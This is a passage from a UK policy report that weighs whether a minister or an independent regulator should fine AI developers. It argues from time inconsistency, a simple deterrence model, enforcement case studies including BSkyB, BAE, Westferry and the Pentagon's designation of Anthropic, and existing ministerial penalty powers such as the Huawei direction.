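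The case against a minister as the decision-maker starts with the many other things ministers want from AI developers. The government has long combined promoting AI and protecting against its risks in one job. In a February 2025 speech, the then technology secretary both promised one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation and spoke about managing AI's risks (Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). The two roles have since become more entangled.

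The Budget package of autumn 2026 shows how closely the government works with the AI developers a minister might have to penalise. It included a biosecurity laboratory funded by up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic and £100 million from the government, according to Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*. The package also gave AISI another £120 million and set aside £60 million to support AI contracts in areas including the NHS. A minister deciding whether to fine OpenAI would therefore be dealing with a company that is a partner in a public project, may supply public services, and makes models that AISI wants to test. During the same period, National Cyber Security Centre experts were working with OpenAI to contain a flaw in the programming language PHP that had taken 32 government services offline.

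Most of these relationships are within the centre of government. The Cabinet Office houses AISI and leads on AI adoption across the Civil Service. Raconteur reported that it also jointly governs, with the business department, the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in domestic companies. Ownership could distort enforcement in the other direction, since a government that holds shares in a British developer would benefit when a foreign competitor pays a large fine.

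All of this could happen under an honest minister. Someone who has spent a year persuading a company to build a laboratory will know its executives, hear its explanations first and find them plausible. Andrew McDonald of Politico, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, wrote that Narayan had kept his "good standing with the tech industry" as he rose. That standing is useful to a minister for AI, but it would be a problem for someone judging the industry's breaches.

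Defenders of ministerial enforcement can argue that policing AI helps to promote it. The committee argued that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, so a minister who wants growth should also want credible enforcement. This may well be true over ten years. In a particular case, though, the minister would face the consequences of a fine within weeks, perhaps a cancelled investment, while public trust would grow slowly and might help a successor.

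### A penalty in negotiations with Washington

A British fine will often fall on an American company, which the US government may want to protect. If a minister decides the case, American negotiators know that the minister they are dealing with, or a Cabinet colleague, can drop the penalty. They can offer a lower tariff or restored access to a blocked model in return. The British side might also propose such a deal first. Either way, the penalty would depend on something unrelated to the breach, which is what this report means by politicisation.

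Burnham's diplomatic plans would strengthen the temptation. He wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit he will host on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. An agreement without the United States would be worth much less. A minister deciding in October 2027 whether to impose a large fine on an American company would surely think about the summit, and might even be right that the compact would save more lives than the fine.

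An independent decision-maker would let British negotiators say truthfully that the case was out of their hands. This protection has limits, because Washington could still press the government to repeal the underlying law or cut the regulator's budget. But those steps are public and slow, whereas a minister can drop a case in a telephone call. (Documented cases of political influence on enforcement, which the next section examines, give some idea of how often such pressure works.)

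### Threats that cost too much to carry out

Conflicts of interest and trade pressure both weaken a penalty threat through what economists call time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when a government announces it but no longer best when the time comes to act. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977).

One of Kydland and Prescott's examples concerned a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. If people build anyway, letting the houses flood becomes worse than paying for the dams, so the government pays. The builders foresee this and ignore the announcement. The government ends up with houses on the flood plain and the cost of the dams, even though it chose sensibly at each point and nobody was weak or corrupt. Kydland and Prescott concluded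 that governments often do better to bind themselves to rules than to decide afresh each time.

Commitments are hard to keep when circumstances change, so later economists proposed delegating decisions. Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that a society could benefit from a central banker who cared more about inflation than the public did, because that person would raise interest rates when necessary. Britain let the Bank of England set interest rates in 1997 partly for this kind of reason. Advocates of independent regulators have applied the same reasoning to utilities. Once an electricity company has built a power station, a government is tempted to force its prices down to please voters. Investors who expect this will not build, and a regulator outside the electoral cycle can reassure them.

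A government is more likely to be too lenient than too harsh when penalising AI developers, whereas with utilities the danger is that it will be too harsh once the company has committed its money. Before a breach, a minister wants every developer to believe that a fine would follow. After the breach, the model is already in use, the fine cannot undo the harm, and imposing it may lose the country an investment, a testing agreement or a favour from the US government. A developer that can foresee this has less reason to comply.

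The threat to legislate is already a mild example. In August 2026, two years after Labour pledged binding rules, Narayan was still telling Reuters that Britain might regulate if the voluntary system stopped working. Two months later he promised in a speech, reported in Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*, that "We will use every power at our disposal." He was talking about making Britain hard to attack with AI, not specifically about penalties. The delay has other explanations, including a change of prime minister and doubt about what the rules should be. But a developer that watched those two years would have learned to take British warnings less seriously.

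Delegating penalties to an independent regulator makes the threat of them believable, but it also makes leniency harder to obtain when leniency would be right. Rogoff recognised this problem in central banking, where a banker devoted to low inflation may respond too little when a shock throws people out of work. Similarly, a regulator that cares only about safety might impose a ruinous fine on a company in the week when hospitals most need the company's help.

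### How sure the company must be

A small model shows how much a minister's reluctance could matter. All the numbers in it are invented. Let *p* be the probability that someone detects a breach, *q* the probability that the minister then imposes a penalty, *F* the size of the penalty and *c* the cost of complying. A company that cares only about money complies if

*p* × *q* × *F* > *c*.

The left-hand side is the average penalty the company can expect if it breaks the rule. Suppose that *p* is 0.6, *F* is £50 million and *c* is £20 million. If the minister were certain to act, the expected penalty would be 0.6 × £50 million, or £30 million, and the company would comply. Since the minister may not act, the company multiplies £30 million by *q*. The result exceeds £20 million only if *q* is greater than 20/30, or about 0.67. A minister who acts in three cases out of five does not deter this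 company, because the expected penalty is £18 million. If the minister acts in four cases out of five, the expected penalty rises to £24 million and the company complies.

The required value of *q* changes a good deal with the other numbers.

| Situation | *p* | *F* | *c* | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | £50m | £20m | 0.67 |
| Developer shares less with AISI | 0.45 | £50m | £20m | 0.89 |
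| Minister halves the fine | 0.6 | £25m | £20m | no value is enough |
| Parliament doubles the fine | 0.6 | £100m | £20m | 0.33 |
| Fine of 2% of a £20bn turnover | 0.6 | £400m | £20m | 0.08 |

The second row helps to explain why it is hard to choose an enforcer. Suppose that AISI imposed the fines and was much more willing to act than a minister, with *q* at 0.9. If developers responded by sharing less, so that *p* fell to 0.4, the expected penalty would be £18 million, the same as with the minister who acts in three cases out of five. A regulator that acted firmly and left AISI's access intact would produce a higher expected penalty than either.

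Raising the maximum fine may not make up for a timid minister, because *q* probably falls as *F* rises. In the last row, a developer facing a £400 million fine should comply even if it thinks the minister will act in only one case out of ten. But a fine that large would cause a far bigger dispute with the company and its home government than one of £50 million, so the minister would be less likely to impose it. If *q* dropped to 0.05, the expected penalty would be £12 million and the company would again ignore the rule.

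Nobody knows the real value of *q* for AI developers, since no minister has yet had the power. The Critical Third Parties regime in finance offers weak evidence. Under it, the government decides which technology companies are so important to banks and insurers that financial regulators should supervise them. In January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee complained that the government had not designated a single company more than a year after the regime was set up, as reported in CoinGeek's *UK's AI approach in finance risks harm to consumers and systems*. Designating a company is different from fining it, and new regimes often begin slowly, but the case is relevant because the decision fell to ministers and the candidates included large AI and cloud companies.

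### Reputation and the UK market

In the model, a fine is the only cost of being caught, but customers may also leave a developer that broke a safety rule. Suppose the bad publicity costs the company £20 million. If AISI publishes every breach it detects, the company suffers that loss whatever the minister does, and *q* must exceed only about 0.27. If the public learns of the breach only when the minister imposes a fine, the company may escape both costs, and *q* must exceed about 0.48. Public reporting by AISI, which the 2024 paper recommended, would therefore reduce the damage a reluctant minister can do. It would work less well on developers whose customers care mainly about price and performance.

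A minister who fines the first offender despite an immediate loss may also gain a reputation for toughness that persuades other developers to comply, which would make the loss worthwhile. Central banks have built credibility in roughly this way, but it took them decades. Peter Kyle and Liz Kendall both served as technology secretary in the two years before Burnham abolished the post, so a developer has little reason to assume that the next minister will be as tough as the last.

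Access to the UK market can strengthen or weaken the threat. A developer that earns £15 million a year in Britain will not spend £20 million to comply. It will break the rule while the expected penalty is below £15 million and leave once it is higher, so the threat can drive it out but not make it comply. A developer that earns £300 million a year would lose far more from exclusion than from a £50 million fine. If the penalty were a year's exclusion, *q* would have to exceed only 0.11. But the minister would also cut off every British business and public service that used the model, which would make the threat still harder to carry out.

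The cost of complying may also be much larger than £20 million. If compliance means postponing a launch, a company with a turnover of £20 billion might lose tens of millions of pounds in a week, and once the cost passes £30 million no value of *q* is enough. Some companies may also have no British assets from which to collect a fine. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that most of the advanced models come from companies beyond Britain's jurisdiction, and that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are hard to control after release. If the government had a 50% chance of collecting, the expected penalty in the starting case would fall to £15 million at most, even if the minister always acted. An independent regulator would face the same difficulty.

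The formula also assumes that companies calculate whether breaking a rule is worthwhile. Many comply because their lawyers insist on it or because their staff believe in the rules, and even a small risk of a public finding may be enough to deter them. The formula is most useful in the cases that matter most to enforcement, where a company has a strong commercial reason to break a rule and the time to work out the consequences.

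### Interim powers that stay

Supporters of a ministerial power might accept much of this but reply that it would last only a few years. The Tony Blair Institute wanted any new regulator set up with as little delay as possible, so that companies would know what to expect. But once ministers can impose fines, a regulator seems less urgent. Creating one takes parliamentary time and money, and requires a minister to give up influence over some of the world's richest companies.

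Temporary ministerial powers can last for decades. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, after the Birmingham pub bombings, and gave the home secretary exceptional powers, including the power to exclude people from Great Britain. Successive governments renewed or re-enacted the legislation until the Terrorism Act 2000 replaced it with a permanent law. Continuing terrorism partly explains the renewals, and one example cannot show how often temporary powers last. But AI risks are also unlikely to end by a set date, and a minister asked to hand over the power could cite a recent incident as a reason to keep it.

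Two parliamentary committees have recommended going directly to a regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants its proposed bill to create one, and in September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. If the government introduced such a bill in the next session, ministers would need a penalty power only until the regulator had recruited its staff. Otherwise, the interim minister could make these decisions for as long as the home secretary held the temporary powers of 1974.

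## How political influence changes enforcement decisions

No British minister has yet had the power to fine a company for what its AI models do, so evidence about political influence has to come from similar decisions. Five cases are unusually well documented, though none involved a minister fining a company for breaking a rule. Each shows a different way politics can affect, or appear to affect, a decision about a particular company: through the choice of target, the dropping of a case, the timing, the severity of the terms, or the use of a punishing measure to win something else.

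| Case | Who decided | The decision | How close it came to a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSkyB, 2010–11 | Business secretary, then culture secretary | Whether regulators should examine a media takeover | Not a penalty; the decision did not depend on any breach |
| BAE, 2006 | Director of the Serious Fraud Office | Ending a bribery investigation | No penalty; the case ended before any finding of guilt |
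| Westferry, 2020 | Housing secretary | Planning permission for a large development | Not a penalty, but the date was worth about £40 million to the developer |
| SNC-Lavalin, 2018–19 | Director of public prosecutions, whom the attorney general could overrule | Whether to offer a settlement instead of a trial | A choice between kinds of penalty |
| Anthropic, 2026 | US defense secretary | Excluding a supplier from defence work | Not a penalty in form, though one judge called it retaliation |

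The BSkyB and Westferry cases are legally the closest to the proposed power, because in both a secretary of state was making a quasi-judicial decision. The subject matter of the BAE and SNC-Lavalin cases is more similar, since both companies faced allegations of serious wrongdoing.

### Choosing the target

In June 2010 News Corporation, Rupert Murdoch's media company, announced a bid for the 61% of the satellite broadcaster BSkyB that it did not already own. The business secretary, Vince Cable, had to decide whether regulators should examine the takeover's effect on media plurality, meaning the number of separate owners who control the news. The law required him to decide alone and to ignore wider political and economic considerations. *Media Policy*, part of the report of the judge-led Leveson Inquiry into the press, reconstructed what happened from emails, text messages and sworn evidence.

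Cable's officials at first advised him not to intervene. He came to doubt that advice after reading submissions from News Corporation's competitors, and ordered an examination in November. Around the same time, he let another newspaper group, Northern & Shell, buy Channel 5 without an examination. He could explain the difference because Northern & Shell's papers had about 10 to 14% of the market, against 37% for News Corporation's, and Channel 5 bought its news from Sky. Lord Justice Leveson, who led the inquiry, thought Cable's reasons for intervening were proper and well supported.

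On 3 December two *Daily Telegraph* reporters, posing as constituents, recorded Cable saying "I have declared war on Mr Murdoch and I think we're going to win". The BBC published the remark on 21 December, and that afternoon the prime minister, David Cameron, took the case away from Cable, who accepted that he had created an appearance of bias but denied that he would have been biased.

A minister can have good grounds for pursuing a company and also be hostile to it, and nobody can easily tell which came first. Outsiders could compare the takeover that Cable sent to the regulators with the one he let through, because companies announce takeovers. But if two AI developers report incidents late and a minister fines only the one whose owner has attacked the government, the public may never learn that the other was also late. The minister could also nearly always justify the choice by pointing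 to some difference between them, such as a few more days' delay.

Pressure from the company had contributed to Cable's outburst. A Liberal Democrat colleague, Norman Lamb, told him that a News Corporation lobbyist had hinted at worse coverage in Murdoch's newspapers if the decision went against the company. Leveson concluded that Lamb could legitimately have taken this as a threat, though the lobbyist probably did not intend one. Cable said that such reports had made him angry. Lobbying a minister for leniency can therefore also politicise a decision by making the minister hostile instead.

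### Dropping a case

In 2004 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes serious fraud and bribery, began investigating the arms manufacturer BAE Systems over the Al-Yamamah contracts, under which Britain supplied military aircraft to Saudi Arabia. The following year BAE lobbied the attorney general to stop the investigation, and ministers raised concerns, but the investigation continued. In 2006 the SFO tried to access Swiss bank accounts. Saudi representatives then threatened to end cooperation against terrorism and to abandon a purchase of Typhoon fighter jets.

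Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote to the attorney general in December 2006 about the danger to national security. The British ambassador in Riyadh told the SFO's director, Robert Wardle, that lives in Britain were at risk. Wardle, an independent official, ended the investigation on 14 December without a formal order from any minister.

Campaigners challenged Wardle in court, and in April 2008 the High Court ruled that he had acted unlawfully by giving in to a threat. Three months later, in *R (Corner House Research) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2008), the House of Lords, then the highest court, unanimously reversed that ruling. The judges accepted that Wardle had weighed the risk to life against the importance of the prosecution, and that the law left this judgement to him. One of them, Baroness Hale, still found it distasteful that an independent official should feel obliged to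 give way to threats.

A prosecutor can properly consider whether a case would put people at risk of terrorism, but not whether it would lose an aircraft order. The OECD's anti-bribery convention, which Britain had joined, says that national economic interest and relations with another state must not influence bribery cases. Wardle said he had given no weight to commercial interests. But the same threat had put both lives and jet sales at risk, so he would have made the same announcement whichever concern had motivated the people advising him. Saudi Arabia ordered 72 Typhoons in September 2007.

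An American threat on behalf of an AI developer could similarly combine security and commercial pressure. If Washington threatened to stop sharing intelligence and to raise tariffs, a minister could drop the penalty and truthfully cite only the threat to intelligence. The BAE case also shows that an independent decision-maker may yield to a severe enough threat, although Wardle resisted the commercial arguments and yielded only after a warning about deaths.

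BAE was still punished in the United States, where in 2010 it pleaded guilty to charges including conspiring to make false statements about its anti-corruption measures, and paid $400 million. If Britain dropped a case against an American AI developer to please Washington, American prosecutors would be much less likely to take it up.

### Moving the date

On 14 January 2020, Robert Jenrick, then housing secretary, overruled the planning inspector and approved Northern & Shell's £1 billion development at the former Westferry printworks in east London. New rules that took effect the next day would have cost the developer about £40 million more in local charges, according to Transparency International UK (2020). Jenrick had shared a table with the company's owner, Richard Desmond, at a Conservative fundraising dinner two months before the approval. Two weeks after the approval, the company gave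 the party £12,000, the Big Issue reported.

Tower Hamlets, the local council, went to court and asked for the government's internal documents. Jenrick conceded before a judge could decide whether he had to produce them. In the resulting court order, quoted in Inside Housing's *Planning permission for 1,500-home development quashed*, he accepted that his decision was "unlawful by reason of apparent bias". Housing Today's *Media mogul’s scheme for 1,524 homes has had controversial permission rescinded* reported that the government denied any actual bias. Exchange Chambers' *Secretary of State Admits ‘Apparent Bias’* explained that the concession concerned the timing of the decision, which would have led an informed observer to see a real possibility that the minister favoured the developer.

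Under pressure from MPs, Jenrick released the papers in June (Jenrick, 2020, *Westferry Printworks*). According to Transparency International UK, they appeared to show that the developer asked him to approve the scheme before the charge applied, and that officials then wrote of his "insistence" on meeting that deadline. Another minister later reconsidered the appeal and dismissed it (Landmark Chambers, *Westferry Printworks appeal dismissed*).

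The papers do not prove that Jenrick wanted to do Desmond a favour. A housing secretary might believe that an extra £40 million would stop a 1,500-home scheme from going ahead. But Jenrick could have given that reason in the decision letter and let the council answer it. Choosing the date also let him change how much the developer would pay without deciding anything about the charge itself.

A minister with a penalty power could similarly time decisions to help a company. A company planning to sell shares would benefit if a finding came out after the sale. If Parliament had just raised the maximum fine for future decisions, the minister could spare a company the higher maximum by deciding its case the week before the change took effect. The minister would not need to mention money in either case, and departments are late so often that one more delay would attract little notice.

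Westferry came to light largely because Tower Hamlets stood to lose tens of millions of pounds from the favour and had planning lawyers who could challenge it. If a minister delays or reduces a fine on an AI developer, the Treasury loses the money, and it is unlikely to sue because it is part of the same government.

### Softening the terms

Within about three hours of the BBC's report, Cameron took the BSkyB case from Cable and gave it to the culture secretary, Jeremy Hunt. The government's senior lawyer advised that Hunt's public remarks about Murdoch did not disqualify him. No one told the lawyer that Hunt had sent Cameron a private memo about the bid in November, or that he had texted Murdoch's son James earlier that day to congratulate him on European regulators clearing the bid.

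Hunt had to decide whether to send the takeover for a full competition inquiry or accept promises from News Corporation, including a plan to separate Sky News from the rest of the company. This was close to settling an enforcement case, since the company offered concessions to avoid a longer and riskier process. The strength of the promises mattered as the size of a fine would.

The Leveson Inquiry found no credible evidence that Hunt was actually biased. He followed Ofcom's advice and gave News Corporation 24 hours to agree in principle to terms it disliked, including an independent chairman for Sky News. The conduct of his special adviser, Adam Smith, was more of a problem. A News Corporation lobbyist, Frédéric Michel, sent Smith a great many friendly messages, and Smith sometimes replied as if they were on the same side. In one text he claimed to have been "causing a lot of chaos and moaning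 from people here on your behalf". He later said this was untrue and he had only wanted to placate Michel. By contrast, the civil servant in charge of the case exchanged 23 short texts with Michel in six months, all about procedure.

Leveson thought the messages would have supported a strong claim of apparent bias if Hunt had accepted the company's promises. Hunt never had to decide, because News Corporation withdrew the bid in July 2011 during the scandal over phone hacking at one of its newspapers. Most of the relevant messages reached the inquiry from the company's files, so someone searching only the department's records might have concluded that the process was impartial.

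In Canada the pressure came from the prime minister and his officials. The engineering company SNC-Lavalin faced charges of bribery and fraud over its work in Libya, and a conviction could have barred it from federal contracts for years. In 2018 Parliament created a new kind of settlement, in which a company admits its conduct, pays a penalty and avoids a conviction. That September the director of public prosecutions decided not to offer one to SNC-Lavalin. The attorney general, Jody Wilson-Raybould, could have overruled her but declined to.

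Over the next four months, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, his staff and other officials repeatedly asked Wilson-Raybould to reconsider or seek an outside opinion, stressing the jobs at risk. At one meeting, by her account, Trudeau also mentioned a coming election in Quebec and his own seat there. The law on the new settlements forbade prosecutors to consider the national economic interest in foreign bribery cases. Canada's ethics commissioner, Mario Dion (2019), concluded in the *Trudeau II Report* that Trudeau had broken the Conflict of Interest Act by trying to influence her. Trudeau accepted responsibility but maintained he had been defending jobs.

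Wilson-Raybould did not give way, and in January 2019 Trudeau moved her to a less senior post, though he denied that the case was the reason. That December, a subsidiary of SNC-Lavalin pleaded guilty to fraud and agreed to pay C$280 million. The pressure failed in its immediate aim, but the case shows that the person with the legal power may not be the one with the political motive. The prime minister could also dismiss a British secretary of state who wanted to fine an AI developer, and the prime minister speaks personally to the heads of the largest AI companies.

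### Winning something else

The dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic began with a $200 million contract they agreed in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, and the negotiations failed.

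On 3 March 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes. The department could already stop buying Claude, but the designations also let it forbid its contractors to use Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic's supporters saw this as punishment for refusing the government's terms and publicly criticising its plans. The department said it was protecting military operations from a supplier that might restrict its product at a critical moment.

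Two courts then considered largely the same facts and disagreed about the motive. In August a federal judge in California found the first designation baseless and called it "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech and that the company had suffered real harm. But it found "no causal connection" between the speech and the harm because Hegseth had acted over the failed negotiations, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

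The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference in outcome. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). The appeals court held that the broader law requires no malicious intent and that the secretary's reasonable concern was enough (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department had skipped procedures that the law required before such an order, but the majority treated this as a harmless error.

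Whether the designation was politicised, in this report's sense, therefore depends partly on what Congress meant the law to do. If the law is meant to keep hostile states out of military systems, Hegseth used it for leverage in a dispute over contract terms. But he was supposed to consider that dispute if the law is meant to remove any supplier who might limit how a system works. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer pointed out that the government kept using Claude after the designation, which casts some doubt on whether the danger was urgent, though an armed force may need time to replace software it relies on.

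The California judge's permanent injunction blocks the first designation, but the second remains in force, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. By 13 November Anthropic had asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thought the request had a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflicting ruling in California.

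For Britain, the Anthropic dispute is most relevant to the national security powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, especially the new clause on directions about particular vendors. A minister who wanted AISI to have better access to a model could mention during negotiations that a direction to the company's customers was also under consideration. If the company gave in, the minister might never have to issue the direction, and a court would then have no decision to review. The Anthropic dispute became public partly because the company refused.

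### Counting many decisions

Most of these cases came to light by chance, for example because of a hidden recorder or because a council had money at stake. These five famous cases show how political influence can operate, but not how common it is. To estimate that, researchers compare large numbers of enforcement decisions and test whether companies with political connections do better than others.

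In *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (2014), Maria Correia examined whether the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices company accounts and financial markets, treated politically connected companies differently. She measured connections by companies' long-term political donations and lobbying spending. Connected companies were less likely to face SEC enforcement, and those that did face it paid lower penalties on average.

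Such a gap does not by itself prove favouritism, because connected companies may break the rules less often. Large companies that donate may, for example, have better accountants. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 connected companies break the rules, compared with 100 of 1,000 unconnected ones. If the regulator punishes one offender in five in each group, it will punish 10 connected companies and 20 unconnected ones. Connected companies would then be punished half as often, even though the regulator did not favour them.

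Correia's more detailed results make that explanation less likely. Donations to politicians well placed to put pressure on the SEC had a stronger association with leniency than other donations. So did payments to lobbyists who had once worked there. Good accountants would not explain why it mattered which politician received the money. Her findings are good evidence that connections matter but weaker evidence of how, because companies choose whom to support, and one that expects trouble with the SEC may both hire its former staff and pay for a better legal defence.

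*Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (Heitz, Wang and Wang, 2023) came closer to an experiment by using close elections to Congress. If two similar companies have each donated to a candidate, and one candidate wins by half a percentage point while the other loses by the same margin, chance largely decides which company gains a connection in Congress. Later differences in how regulators treat the two companies are therefore probably due to that connection. Companies that had backed narrow winners received more lenient treatment from environmental regulators.

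This design largely deals with the problem that companies choose which politicians to support, but it cannot show whether the new member of Congress called the agency or officials became cautious without a call. The result is also based on politicians in close races, who may work harder for their donors than those in safe seats.

Elections can influence enforcement even without donations. In *The Selective Enforcement of Government Regulation*, Gulen and Myers found weaker enforcement of the Clean Water Act in battleground states, where either party might win a presidential election. The Act limits what factories and other sites may discharge into rivers, and a president gains more from pleasing employers in a battleground state than in one already won or lost. States move in and out of contention over time, which helps researchers separate the effect of politics from fixed features such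 as local industry. This does not rule out every other explanation, because a state losing factories may become more closely contested as its residents grow more worried about jobs.

Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) studied who runs regulators, not what they decide. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* covers more than 700 senior appointments at over 100 agencies in 16 western European countries between 1996 and 2013. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to get these jobs at agencies with greater legal independence. A plausible explanation is that a government that cannot give an agency orders takes more care over who leads it. However, the study shows an association, and governments may choose both to protect an agency and to fill it with allies because its work is politically important. It also does not measure whether party appointees punish companies differently. (Outside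 pressure on independent regulators is a separate matter, which the section on alternatives to a minister takes up.)

### From American agencies to British ministers

The first three studies concern American enforcement, and money plays a different role in British politics. American companies cannot give directly to candidates for Congress, but they run committees that collect donations from staff and pass them on, and some spend heavily on lobbying. British law limits what candidates and parties may spend on campaigns, so a typical MP depends much less on company money. An estimate of how much a donation to a member of Congress reduces a penalty is therefore weak evidence for the effect of a donation in Britain.

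The battleground result may apply better to Britain, because it depends on votes rather than donations. British ministers also care about marginal seats, and a data centre or laboratory can create jobs in one. But a frontier AI developer sells the same model across the country, whereas a polluting factory is in one place. The electoral motive would therefore be strong only if the developer were also a large local employer or investor.

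Influence also reaches the decision-maker differently. A member of Congress who wants to help a company has to persuade an agency, and the agency can resist. Under a ministerial penalty power, the minister who meets the donor or lobbyist could also sign the decision, as in the Westferry case. That might make British decisions easier to influence. But the minister's name is on the decision, opponents in Parliament are looking for scandal, and officials can put their objections in writing. We cannot tell from the American studies which of these effects is larger.

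All three studies found leniency, either towards connected companies or in politically important places, which suggests that this is the bias to expect. It fits the earlier inference that a British minister would more often be too gentle with the largest developers than too harsh. The method may explain part of this pattern, since donations identify a politician's friends and there is no equally good public record of enemies. Hostility also occurs, as Cable's remarks and the California judge's findings about Anthropic show.

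Researchers could not repeat these studies on a British penalty power for AI, because there would be too few cases. The American studies used records of many companies and sites, while a British minister might decide ten cases in five years. Suppose that five of the ten companies have close ties to the government, and that the minister fines two of those five and three of the others. A minister who ignored the ties and fined each company with a probability of one half would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, 38% of the time. If the minister fined one connected company and four of the others, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about 5% of the time, which most statisticians would treat as borderline. A biased minister could therefore serve a full term without leaving a statistically detectable pattern. Anyone checking for favouritism would need the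 evidence and reasons in each case, including the cases that ended without a fine.

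## Penalty powers that UK ministers already hold

Besides the 2018 cyber Regulations, Parliament has given ministers, or officials acting for them, the power to fine telecoms companies, investors, businesses that break financial sanctions, developers of self-driving vehicles and makers of internet-connected products. In finance, by contrast, the Treasury chooses which technology suppliers need supervision, and independent regulators supervise them.

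Each of these laws specifies things that the 2024 proposal left open, such as what a minister must prove, how large the fine can be and who can overturn it. Only the sanctions regime has regularly produced published fines, so the evidence on the others comes mostly from the wording of the statutes.

### Orders about risky telecoms suppliers

The law closest to the 2024 proposal grew out of a long argument over Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* amended the Communications Act 2003 so that a secretary of state can designate a supplier as a security risk and order telecoms companies to stop buying its equipment, use less of it or remove it. The section on *Designated vendor directions* (2021) allows such an order only if the minister considers it necessary for national security and considers its requirements proportionate to their aim.

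The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises on how dangerous a supplier's equipment is, Ofcom collects information about whether telecoms companies are complying, and the minister decides whether to penalise those that don't comply. The 2024 paper gave both the advisory and monitoring roles to AISI.

But Ofcom's role depends on the minister. The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* lets the secretary of state direct Ofcom to gather information about a specified company's compliance and report back. A minister who preferred not to learn of a breach could leave that company out of the direction, though Ofcom might still hear of the breach through its other work.

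A minister who has reasonable grounds to believe that a company is breaking an order can send it a notice of intent, which also lists the steps the company should take. After the deadline for a reply, the minister considers any reply and either confirms the decision or tells the company that no further action will follow. The minister can confirm a fine only if satisfied that the company broke the order, and the decision must include reasons.

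The maximum fine is 10% of the turnover of the company's telecoms business, excluding its other businesses. If the breach continues after the decision, the company can owe up to £100,000 more a day. The minister can change the daily maximum through regulations that both Houses approve, but cannot raise the 10% ceiling that way.

The procedure limits the fine in two useful ways. The final fine cannot exceed the amount in the notice, so a minister cannot raise it because the company argued back. Any reduction must reflect the company's reply or its efforts to put things right, which should rule out a discount for an unrelated favour. But a company can put almost anything in its reply, including plans to build a new headquarters, and the Act does not require the minister to ignore such plans.

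The protection against leniency is much weaker. A minister must give reasons for imposing a fine, but not for dropping a case after sending a notice or for never sending one. The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* also lets the minister forbid a company from disclosing what an order contains. There may be good security reasons for that, but outsiders who do not know what the company had to do cannot complain that a minister ignored a breach.

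The enforcement sections also contain no right of appeal, so a company that thought its fine was too high would apparently have to seek judicial review.

Parliament split the enforcement of telecoms security between Ofcom and ministers. Ofcom enforces the same Act's general duties on telecoms companies to protect their networks, with fines of up to 10% of relevant turnover, as the law firm Wiggin explained. Ministers penalise only breaches connected with their own national security orders. The Act is therefore a narrower precedent than the Tony Blair Institute needed, because the institute's proposal would have ministers enforce the ordinary safety rules as well.

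### The Huawei direction of 2022

Ministers first used these powers on 13 October 2022. They designated Huawei and ordered 35 telecoms companies to remove its technology from their public 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). The orders gave legal force to a policy the government had announced two years earlier, after the NCSC advised that American sanctions had made the security of Huawei's products much harder to assess.

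It contained 12 requirements, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003*, and many had their own deadlines. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued directive on Huawei exclusion from 5G networks in UK* lists several:

- an immediate ban on installing new Huawei equipment in 5G networks
- removal from sites significant to national security by 28 January 2023
- a limit of 35% on Huawei's share of full-fibre access networks by 31 October 2023
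- removal from the core of the network, which manages traffic and customers' connections, by 31 December 2023.

The government set two of these dates later than it had first proposed. Comms Business' *Huawei kit removal legal documents handed to operators* reported that the companies got 11 more months to clear the network core and three more months to meet the fibre limit. The government had consulted before issuing the order, and it published its response in *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022).

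An extension like this is a fairly safe form of leniency because the government announced it before anyone had broken the order, and rival companies could see the new dates and object. If a minister had instead kept the original deadline and privately let one operator miss it, that operator would have gained an advantage over competitors who had paid to comply on time.

No minister appears to have announced a fine under the Huawei direction. The operators, most of them large companies, may have obeyed because they depend on the government for licences and planning rules and could have lost a tenth of their turnover. Ministers may also have tolerated some delays. Ofcom sends its findings to the minister, so outsiders cannot tell from the absence of fines which explanation is right.

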